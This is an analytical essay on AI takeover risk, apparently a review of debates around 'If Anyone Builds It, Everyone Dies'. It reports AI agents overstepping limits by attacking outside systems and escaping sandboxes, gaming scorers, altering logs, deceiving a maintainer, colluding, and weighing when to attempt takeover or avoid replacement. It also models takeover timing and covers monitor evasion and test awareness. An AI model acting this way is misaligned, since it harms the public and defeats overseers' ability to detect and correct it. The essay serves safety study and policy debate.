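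Developers can still widen the opportunities in stages, as Barak's Bobs rise from intern to governor. A Bob who steals from the office would probably reveal himself early, but one who behaves well until nobody can punish him would pass every stage except the last. So the gap is narrow for careless, impulsive or mildly dishonest AIs, and wide for a patient AI that cares mainly about the distant future.

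Ryan Greenblatt describes how wide the gap could get. Suppose that AIs above some level of ability *X* can reliably conceal their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level *Y*. Researchers can then study scheming AIs only below *X*, and what they learn has to hold up to *Y*, however many models lie in between. AIs that are bad at hiding their intentions may also differ in other ways from those that are good at it. If *X* and *Y* are close together, or if *Y* is below *X*, the problem mostly disappears. Greenblatt calls the example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. Barak accepts that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but still expects to get useful results from current and upcoming models.

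The speed of progress affects the gap too. If new versions arrive every few days, the last one anyone has properly understood may be far behind the first dangerous one, however small each step was. This is a reason to think Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick to say that speed hardly matters.

Even if the critical try succeeds, every later system that could take over has to be safe as well. Suppose that the last 20 of the 73 versions in the earlier example are dangerous, and that each has a 99 percent chance of being safe. The chance that all 20 are safe is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. At 90 percent each, it is only 12 percent. The chances would improve if safe systems helped to align the next ones. Will MacAskill, whom the LessWrong question also quotes, thinks this is the right way to see the whole problem. People would align an AI slightly below human level by themselves, then use its help to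 align one at human level, and so on up to a strong superintelligence. That works as long as the helpers are trustworthy, but one undetected failure could spoil every step after it.

Matthew Barnett rejects the idea of a critical try. Replying to Harms, he says that no single AI will ever be the "it" of the book's title. He compares AI to the genetic engineering of humans. If the technology kept improving, enhanced people would eventually be better than ordinary people at everything, but there would be no single day when someone created "the superhuman," who then took over. Enhanced people would gradually get more of the good jobs, wealth and political offices. He expects AIs to gain control in the same gradual way, with people fixing mistakes as they go.

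Other commenters replied that this denies the argument's premise without addressing what would follow if it were true. If people can contain a misaligned AI and try again at every stage, there is no After, and Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong. But if at some stage they can't, the critical try has happened, whether or not anybody noticed. Barnett's own picture ends with AIs in control of most things, so at some point people must lose the ability to reverse a mistake. That ability could fade over ten years and across thousands of systems, with plenty of corrections on the way, which is a much better position than having one night to get Sable right. But nobody would know which correction would be the last one people could make, and another of Harms's commenters fears that the point of no return could pass long before anything looked like a takeover.

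## When an AI would attempt takeover, and whether there would be warnings

If AI capability grows gradually, the chance of a successful takeover usually does too. One AI might have a 5 percent chance, a later one 30 percent and a still later one 95 percent. The outcome then depends heavily on which of them tries first.

### When it pays to try

Take a misaligned AI that wants control of the world. Say that a successful takeover is worth 1 to it, a failed attempt is worth *s*, and waiting is worth *w*. If an attempt would succeed with probability *p*, the AI does better to act when

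*p* + (1 − *p*)*s* > *w*.

Suppose failure is worth nothing to the AI, so *s* is 0 and it acts as soon as *p* exceeds *w*. An AI whose developer is about to replace it with a model that has other goals might put *w* at 0.3. It acts once its chance of success passes 30 percent, and about seven in ten such attempts fail, most of them visibly. A failed attempt that does limited harm is a warning shot, because it could prompt people to respond. An AI that loses little by waiting might put *w* at 0.95. It waits until its chance of success passes 95 percent, so its first attempt nearly always succeeds. Before that, people would have seen a long series of gradually improving AIs, none of which had attempted a takeover.

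So gradual growth in capability doesn't guarantee a warning, but a sudden jump makes one less likely. If one model has a 20 percent chance of taking over and its successor has an 80 percent chance, even an impatient AI makes its first attempt at 80 percent. Relying on warning shots is also dangerous, because three independent attempts with a 30 percent chance each carry a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one succeeds.

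The AI will accept a lower chance of success if failing would leave it only slightly worse off than holding off. With *w* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.2, it acts if its chance of success is above 12.5 percent. When *s* equals *w*, any chance of success is worth taking. A high *w* is bad news if it means the AI expects to win later, but it may be good news if the AI is already getting most of what it wants, because then it might never try.

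How long an AI waits before attempting takeover depends on how fast its chance of success is rising and how likely it is to be stopped first. Suppose its chance of success is *p* now and rises by *g* every month, and that each month there is a chance *h* that its developer replaces it or discovers its intentions, which leaves it with nothing. If it waits one more month, its overall chance of success is (1 − *h*)(*p* + *g*), so it stops waiting when *p* exceeds *g*(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*.

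| Monthly rise in the AI's odds | Monthly risk of replacement or discovery | Odds at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 9% |
| 5 points | 30% | 12% |
| 5 points | 10% | 45% |
| 10 points | 10% | 90% |
| 5 points | 1% | As near certainty as it can get |

Slow growth therefore leads to early, weak attempts, while fast growth gives an AI reason to wait. The fourth row differs from the first only in that the odds rise ten times faster, but the likely result changes from a failed attempt to a successful one. This is another reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the speed of progress matters little, and it doesn't involve a sudden jump in capability.

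### What patience takes

A very patient AI has to care about the distant future, since an AI that only wants to finish today's task gains nothing from taking power next year. It also has to judge its odds of success well and hide its intentions while it waits. Because companies replace their models every few months, it usually has to be willing to let a later model act in its place.

In the discussion under his review, Boaz Barak doubts that a model would develop secret goals, care only about taking over, identify with its successors and also bide its time until a model several generations later can act. He gives the example of an AI that already controls a decent-sized company. It could use the company for its own ends, but if it were waiting for its successor to take over the world, it would keep pretending to be perfectly aligned. Barak also points out that many copies of many models would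 be deciding whether to escape. Even if every copy calculated correctly, some of those that tried would get caught.

Ryan Greenblatt replied by asking Barak to suppose that scheming AIs are perfectly allied, so that each is as happy for another to take over as to do so itself. In the table above, the AI would then lose nothing by being replaced, *h* would fall to just the risk of discovery, and the AI would wait much longer. The next section discusses whether different AIs would cooperate like this. Another commenter thinks a moderately capable AI would realise that doing moderate harm would only get it shut down, so it would keep quiet and try to pass its goals to the next generation through the training data it helped to write.

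Others in the discussion give reasons for an AI to hurry. One suggests that it might attempt a takeover with a 10 percent chance of success because it expects more powerful AIs to come later. That makes sense if the later AIs will have different goals, in which case the attempt could serve as a warning shot. But one participant, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects progress to be continuous and still too fast for warning shots to help. He doesn't expect any AI to take over its company's data centre and get caught before another one succeeds. He says that if he did expect that to happen repeatedly, he would agree that people would have several opportunities to learn.

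An AI that overestimates its chance of taking over could also reveal its aims by acting too early. One commenter imagines an AI whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day and that will act when it reaches 23 percent. If its developers trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it will act when the real figure is 18 percent. The developers would then probably stop it and learn what it wanted, but they would have taken an 18 percent risk of losing everything.

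Patience alone also doesn't give an AI the means to win. A reader of titotal's chess essay commented that not even a superintelligence can take over the world just by saying "I love mankind". It needs money, access or allies, and people might notice it acquiring them.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models broke into real outside systems in 2026 while taking cybersecurity tests. None was attempting a takeover, but their behaviour is some of the best available evidence about whether misaligned AIs are patient.

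The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

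Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI (2026) says the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though this caused no real-world harm. AISI's testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

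The motives in these cases were mostly short-term. METR classified the reasoning of 100 OpenAI agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 of them were interested in how the test was scored. Many had been given impossible tasks by accident. Such an agent will fail if it does nothing, so *w* is about equal to *s* and it has little to lose by cheating. One of them reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. It blamed recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence to justify carrying on.

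The models also misread their own situations. Within hours, the OpenAI agents worked out an answer that would have earned full marks. They then spent days trying to fool a scorer that they believed would read the records of their work, but OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic reran the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

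This may not have been an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, and found similar results in other companies' models. An AI with such bad judgment would probably try to take over too early. But if a model's stated beliefs don't determine what it does, its assurances that it has no plans to take over are also weak evidence.

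The evidence about concealment is mixed. At least a fifth of the OpenAI agents that METR studied were interested in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent did so in small trials. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they also tried to get past automated security checks, but they rarely thought about hiding from people and did not hide their reasoning. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 did try to deceive a person, the maintainer, but it did so to complete its task. METR cautions that it relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to search the transcripts and would have had trouble telling if that model was misleading it.

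The other AIs didn't tell humans what was going on. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so, but none of those agents did. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that honest AIs will report dishonest ones, although one agent did recognise the activity as malicious and refuse to take part.

The OpenAI incident is also some evidence that an AI might let a later one act for it. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the group. One decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These sacrifices were small, since many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, and the agents were working on the same kind of task. An AI that would give up a test score for another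 agent might still be unwilling to give up its own future for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Overall, the incidents support Barak's view. The models did serious things that people could discover and study, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. But a patient AI would not have behaved like this, so the incidents aren't evidence of whether patient AIs exist. The absence of takeover attempts is weak evidence too. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of earlier work by METR, the best agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments early in the year but couldn't have made them robust against determined efforts to shut them down. With odds that poor, even the impatient AI that acts at a 30 percent chance of success would not have attempted a takeover.

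### When a model suspects a test

Developers could look for patient AIs by offering them fake opportunities to misbehave. But a patient AI will behave well if it recognises the test, and models are getting better at recognising tests. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

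A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, says that Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the company said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

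One small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work.

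Mythos 5 reacted very differently in July, when it used the idea that it was in a simulation to justify doing harm. The two reactions are consistent, because a model may conclude that nothing it does matters if it thinks the people around it are simulated, but it has a reason to behave if it thinks somebody is grading its character. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may know it is being watched. AISI couldn't rule this out when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither of which spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research.

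Tests can still be useful if a model recognises most of them, but they become much less useful as it comes to recognise nearly all. Suppose a scheming AI takes 1,000 tests, behaves perfectly in those it recognises, and has a 10 percent chance of giving itself away in each of the others. If it recognises 96 percent, 40 tests go unrecognised, and the chance that it passes them all is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5 percent. If it recognises 99.9 percent, only one goes unrecognised, and it has a 90 percent chance of a clean record. A cautious schemer might also behave well whenever it merely suspects a test, and Mythos 5.2 already suspects one in nearly every case.

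Suspicion could also deter a real attempt. If an AI thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its opportunity to seize power is fake, an attempt that would otherwise have a 90 percent chance of success has only a 45 percent chance. An AI that puts *w* at 0.6 would not try. Frequent, convincing fakes might therefore delay a takeover even if they never catch an AI attempting one. But this works only while the AI can't tell fake opportunities from real ones, and the ability to take over the world is very hard to fake.

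Companies also monitor models as they work, and this too is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site ifeng in *AI Has Learned "Mental Arithmetic" and Can Dodge Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes, so models can now do more reasoning without leaving a written record.

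AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

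### What people do with a warning

A warning shot helps only if somebody recognises it and responds. Suppose there is always another AI willing to try at 30 percent odds, and let *r* be the chance that people respond to a failed attempt well enough to prevent all later ones. The chance that some attempt eventually succeeds is then

0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7(1 − *r*)).

The chance of an eventual takeover is 32 percent if *r* is 90 percent, 46 percent if *r* is 50 percent, and 81 percent if *r* is 10 percent. If a patient AI waits until its odds of success are 95 percent, how well people respond to a warning hardly matters, because they probably won't get one. So the quality of institutions matters most if Barak is right about how AIs will behave.

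METR's timeline shows that OpenAI had an early sign of trouble in 2026. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and restarted with a fresh system, which wiped the agents' messages. This repaired the software but didn't change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI approved new experiments on 7 July, the agents were communicating again the next day, and the main attack on Hugging Face followed on 11 July. OpenAI's handling of the first episode was outside METR's remit, so METR didn't establish how much the company knew at the time.

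Anthropic's first interpretation was also too mild. When it disclosed three of its incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered them closer to operational failures because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. After closer study, it withdrew that judgment in September and called the behaviour misaligned. It didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. Its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, and one type of monitor it tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it was misled by the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

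On the other hand, these organisations published their failures, invited outsiders to investigate, and changed how they worked. Within five weeks of its first disclosure, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described stronger monitoring and better-protected test environments. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst ones.

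Better containment makes it harder for the next AI to get out, but companies also want to know whether the AI itself has improved. In Anthropic's simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause could be better training or greater awareness of tests.

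One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming thinks this ambiguity will get worse. He expects observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero whether or not companies solve the underlying problem, because they have a strong incentive to train away any they can see. He also thinks people tolerate more misalignment from a more useful model. If he is right, *r* could fall as AI improves, since companies would have more to lose by stopping and better-looking test results to justify continuing.

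Another commenter asked Barak for the least worrying event that he would expect to cause a pause in AI development. Companies' voluntary safety policies did little to reassure the commenter, since a company can change a policy that becomes too inconvenient.

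## Whether rivals and a prepared world would change the outcome

If capability grows gradually, the first AI able to take over will face companies, armies and governments that already use AIs almost as good as it is. The outcome of a conflict depends on the AI's lead over the defenders, who could be people working with last year's model.

The Elo formula from the odds games gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an AI leads unassisted humans by 1,000 points in skill and that humanity's extra resources are worth 200. The AI's net lead is 800 points, and its expected score is 99 percent. If the defenders have AIs only 100 points weaker than the attacker, the attacker's net lead is −100 points and its expected score falls to 36 percent, although it is as strong as before. The 36 percent figure assumes that the defenders' AIs defend. If they side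 with the attacker instead, its skill lead returns to 1,000 points, and it also gains some of humanity's resources.

### From "current techniques" to "anyone"

Buck Shlegeris bases his main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on how different the world would be when superintelligence is built. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he complains that they switch between two versions of their thesis. One is that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, and the other drops the qualification about techniques. He is sympathetic to the first but sees only two ways to argue from it to the second, and he finds both dubious. Both arguments start from the premise that a superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone.

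One argument includes the further claim that superintelligence will arrive in a world like today's, because it is coming very soon or because weaker AIs will hardly affect anything before then. Shlegeris used to make this argument, until he changed his mind about takeoff speeds. He doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares are making it, since they take no position on when superintelligence will arrive.

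In the other argument, superintelligence might be decades away, and the world may have changed a great deal by the time it arrives. Fairly powerful AI might have been around for some time, and researchers might have far more practice at getting AIs to do what they want. The argument then needs what Shlegeris calls "tricky hypothesis 2", that none of these changes affects the outcome. He rejects this hypothesis, and he thinks the book leaves a big hole in the argument by barely discussing it.

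A sudden jump in capability would therefore help the case for doom, because there would be no intermediate AIs to change the world, and the first argument would work. Without a jump, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that a world full of strong AI would be no better at protecting itself. But people wouldn't necessarily be safe without a jump. Shlegeris says that none of the reasons for hope is airtight, and that many of them require every company with dangerous models to apply its safety measures competently.

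### Each AI helping with the next

Will MacAskill thinks the book skips the crucial period in which AI goes from roughly human level to strong superintelligence. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes his review, in which he accepts that this period might last only months or years. But he thinks people could use vast amounts of AI labour on alignment during that time, and would learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like. His plan, in which each AI helps people align the next, depends on that labour.

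AI speeds up alignment research, but it also speeds up the effort to make AI more powerful. If it makes all research 20 times faster for three years, each gets 60 years' worth of work. People gain only if alignment gets a larger share of the work or if somebody slows the work on more powerful AI. AI might even help alignment less, because AI agents have so far done best at research that a computer can score, and nobody knows how to score whether a model would seize power.

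One reader of Shlegeris's review compares today's alignment research to alchemy, and describes the plan as going from there to a successful first Moon landing in about three years. After some thought, the reader considers the plan "only moderately crazy", and also allows that the task might be closer to flying a blimp than to landing on the Moon. The main uncertainty is how hard the task is, and adding more AI researchers doesn't resolve it.

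This plan is only one of the protections MacAskill relies on. In a discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he contrasts a "kitchen sink approach", which tries many protections at once, with the book's position, which he thinks comes closer to relying on a single one. Using many protections is sensible, but most of those available involve AI, and they would fail together if the AIs doing the monitoring, research and defense were all disloyal.

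### Rivals that might join in

Having AIs from different companies doesn't by itself keep them in check, because if training fails to make one AI loyal, it may fail for the rest as well. A commenter on the LessWrong question argues that if all the AIs are scheming, they can take over together. The same commenter accepts that if one powerful AI really is on humanity's side, people could probably run a misaligned one without it doing much harm.

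Yudkowsky makes a similar argument with a story about a city that raises dragons. A single dragon may grow strong enough to burn the city down, so people have to use its behaviour as a hatchling to predict what it will do then. With a hundred dragons, each with an owner who believes it will serve him, people still have to use the behaviour of a group too weak to destroy the city to predict how a stronger group will behave. That is right, but one bad dragon is no longer enough to destroy the city if the others will fight it.

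The outcome then depends on how many of the AIs are loyal and whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose five companies' best models each have a 50 percent chance of being loyal. The chance that all five are disloyal is about 3 percent if the chances are independent, but 50 percent if shared training methods make them all loyal or all disloyal. Real companies use similar methods and much of the same data, so the true figure is probably well above 3 percent. A single loyal AI might not be enough to prevent a takeover unless it is strong enough to stop the others or people believe its warnings.

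Disloyal AIs wouldn't automatically be allies, since an AI that wants paperclips has no use for a world full of staples, so they would have to make a deal. Suppose ten equally strong AIs agree to take over and split the world equally, with a 90 percent chance of success. Each gets a tenth of the world if they succeed and nothing if they fail, so its expected share is 9 percent. An AI that cares about its expected share would do better to warn people if people could credibly offer it more than that. People might find such an offer hard to make, and an AI that expects to be retrained anyway has little to lose by joining.

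AIs that conspired to take over would also have to trust one another afterwards. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. If so, AIs might be able to make them too, especially if they can inspect one another's code.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that AIs can cooperate without any such machinery. But those agents all came from one company, so the attack is only weak evidence about how rival companies' AIs would treat one another.

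### Defending with AI

Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. In computer security, defenders have one large advantage because they can search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it, but they have to be thorough. If a system has 1,000 serious flaws and the defenders' AI finds 99 percent of them, ten remain. An attacker with a 5 percent chance of finding each one has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. If the defenders find 99.9 percent, one remains, and the attacker's chance is 5 percent.

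Biology is less favourable to defenders. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders by making new biological weapons possible. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still need months to produce enough. The attacker faces slow laboratory work too, but it can choose when to strike. It also has only one weapon to make, while the defenders may have to supply billions of people. Stockpiled masks and better ventilation would work against many diseases nobody has seen yet. Gradual growth in AI capability allows time to prepare them, if governments are willing to pay for protection against something that hasn't happened.

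### Paperclips and zinc

Even an AI that could win a war might prefer to trade. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy or steal it. He works through four cases in which people have less and less power over the AI.

In the first case, people can punish theft, and they will if they would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it. The AI can work this out too, so it pays for the zinc. Otherwise, they have no reason to carry out the threat, and the AI steals the zinc.

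In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other territories and people can move some of their production there. Stealing everything gives the AI a large gain *S* once, then only a small income *s* in each later period, because its victims have left. Taking a moderate share gives it *T* every time. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values a gain next period compared with the same gain now. It takes the moderate share if

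*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*S* − *s*).

With *S* at 100, *T* at 30 and *s* at 10, *δ* has to be at least 0.78, so the AI has to be fairly patient.

In the third case, the AI has no rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. They will still produce less if the AI takes everything, so the same formula applies, and a patient AI taxes them as a sensible autocrat would. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, though he expects the AI to provide food, healthcare and education if these make people more productive.

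In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. People can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on. The AI then has nothing worth stealing and can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, the AI pays in advance as long as it values later delivery at least 60 percent as much as immediate delivery. Otherwise it ignores them, and they stay at subsistence level. This case leaves out threats, which real bandits can use to make people work.

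| What people can still do | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishment costs people less than theft |
| Move production to a rival AI's territory | Takes a moderate share | A patient AI |
| Nothing, because one AI rules everywhere | Taxes them | A patient AI |
| Produce less for an AI with one chance to steal | Pays in advance | An AI willing to wait for delivery |

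Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This is an argument against extinction more than against takeover, because in Thompson's third case the AI already rules the world and people can do nothing about it.

The argument against extinction also depends on the AI needing what people produce. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at everything might leave zinc to them, because it has better uses for its own thinking. But people also take up land and energy. Let *R* be what the AI would earn in each period by using that land and energy for its own machines. After getting rid of everybody it would earn *R* instead of *s*, so it keeps people only if

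*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*S* − *R*).

If *R* is 29, *δ* has to be almost 0.99. If *R* is 40, which is more than people pay in tax, no amount of patience is enough. A patient AI then has more reason to remove people, because it will collect the extra income for longer. *R* is low today because machines need human workers, but it would rise as robots and automatic factories improved.

Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly, suggesting that people could pay it to do less damage. It is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing they have or could take whatever it needs.

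Some researchers want AIs that care only about the near future, because such an AI has less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. But Thompson warns, based on his model, that if one became powerful anyway, it would take everything at once. A patient AI is harder to catch before a takeover, but it may rule more mildly afterwards, at least while it still needs workers.

### Losing control without a fight

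People can lose the power to punish an AI even if it never gets smarter. Suppose an AI does $10 billion in damage, and switching it off for a week would cost the country $1 billion. The government would switch it off. Ten years later, the same AI runs the payment system and half the hospitals, so switching it off for a week would cost $100 billion, and the government might put up with the damage. Nobody decided to give up control, and each step towards relying on the AI may have been reasonable.

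In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose the ability to do much about the risk. That may come long before any open conflict. Another writer points out that much of the stock market's value now depends on investment in AI, and that people already use this as an argument against banning AI development, which they couldn't have done five years earlier.

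Gradual growth may replace one sudden danger with a slower one that is harder to notice. Shlegeris expects substantial risk from AIs much weaker than the ones in the book, partly because people might hand control to them, deliberately or not. He also thinks a takeover by an AI only just strong enough to win could kill more people than one by a vastly superior AI. The weaker AI might have to kill people to get their resources, even if it didn't want to, whereas the stronger one could probably succeed without killing them.

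### When a small lead grows

Rivalry protects people only while the rivals stay close in capability. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months can become a much larger advantage without either company making a sudden jump. If software efficiency doubles every four months, a company three months ahead has software about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. With the same three-month lead, its software is eight times as efficient if efficiency doubles every month, and about 90 times as efficient if it doubles every two weeks.

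It is unclear whether such a gap would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence, so that a country with nuclear weapons could no longer deter an attack. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them, and others who expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. A false belief that one side is about to win could also be dangerous, because it might make the other side quicker to shoot in a crisis.

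A misaligned AI in the leading company would inherit the company's lead over its rivals. Better security for model weights would make it harder for that AI to escape and for criminals to steal it. But it would also make it harder for rivals to catch up, which could weaken the balance of power between AIs.

### Buying time

Laws and defences take time to prepare, and several attempts to gain more time began in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories said competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

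On 30 November, Anthropic said it had done so to a degree. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

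Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run may delay dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group's model estimates a median delay of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, so it can presumably start the training run with better methods than it would have had six weeks earlier.

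Waiting periods do more because they interrupt the feedback loop in which each AI helps build the next. Amodei proposes that the law initially require waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's median estimates, which it calls highly uncertain, assume companies keep to the waiting periods throughout the takeoff.

| Wait before a new model may help to improve the next | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
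|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic is willing to slow down too little. He had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he says that braking only to 85 would have been a better comparison, and that the driver needs to stop the car. He has a point that a 14-day wait is too short. METR's staff needed eleven weeks at Anthropic for their investigation, so 60 to 90 days would be about right for one study of that kind.

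On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, when one of its agents got out of a sandbox, and that the pause set it back against its competitors.

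OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but later training could make a model much better at hacking or long-term planning without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI also hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without those answers, a cautious company can't count on its rivals stopping when it does.

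Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree on it. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Under its plan, development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

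## What probability the argument supports

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends partly on how likely takeover is. People who give a figure may be estimating either the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would succeed if it tried to take over, or the chance that a takeover happens at all. These two probabilities can be very different.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is a good example. Harms wrote a long reply to the review and checked its five steps with him. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 90 percent chance that someone eventually builds superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, and a 30 percent chance that better alignment methods fail too. He then gives a 40 percent chance that no near miss leads people to shut the AIs down, and an 80 percent chance that the AIs are able to kill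 or disempower everyone. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the total is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 percent.

He thinks an AI that reached the last step would probably win. Raising the probability of that step to 100 percent would increase his overall estimate to only 3.2 percent. A reader can therefore accept the arguments about cavalry regiments and chess programs and still think takeover is unlikely.

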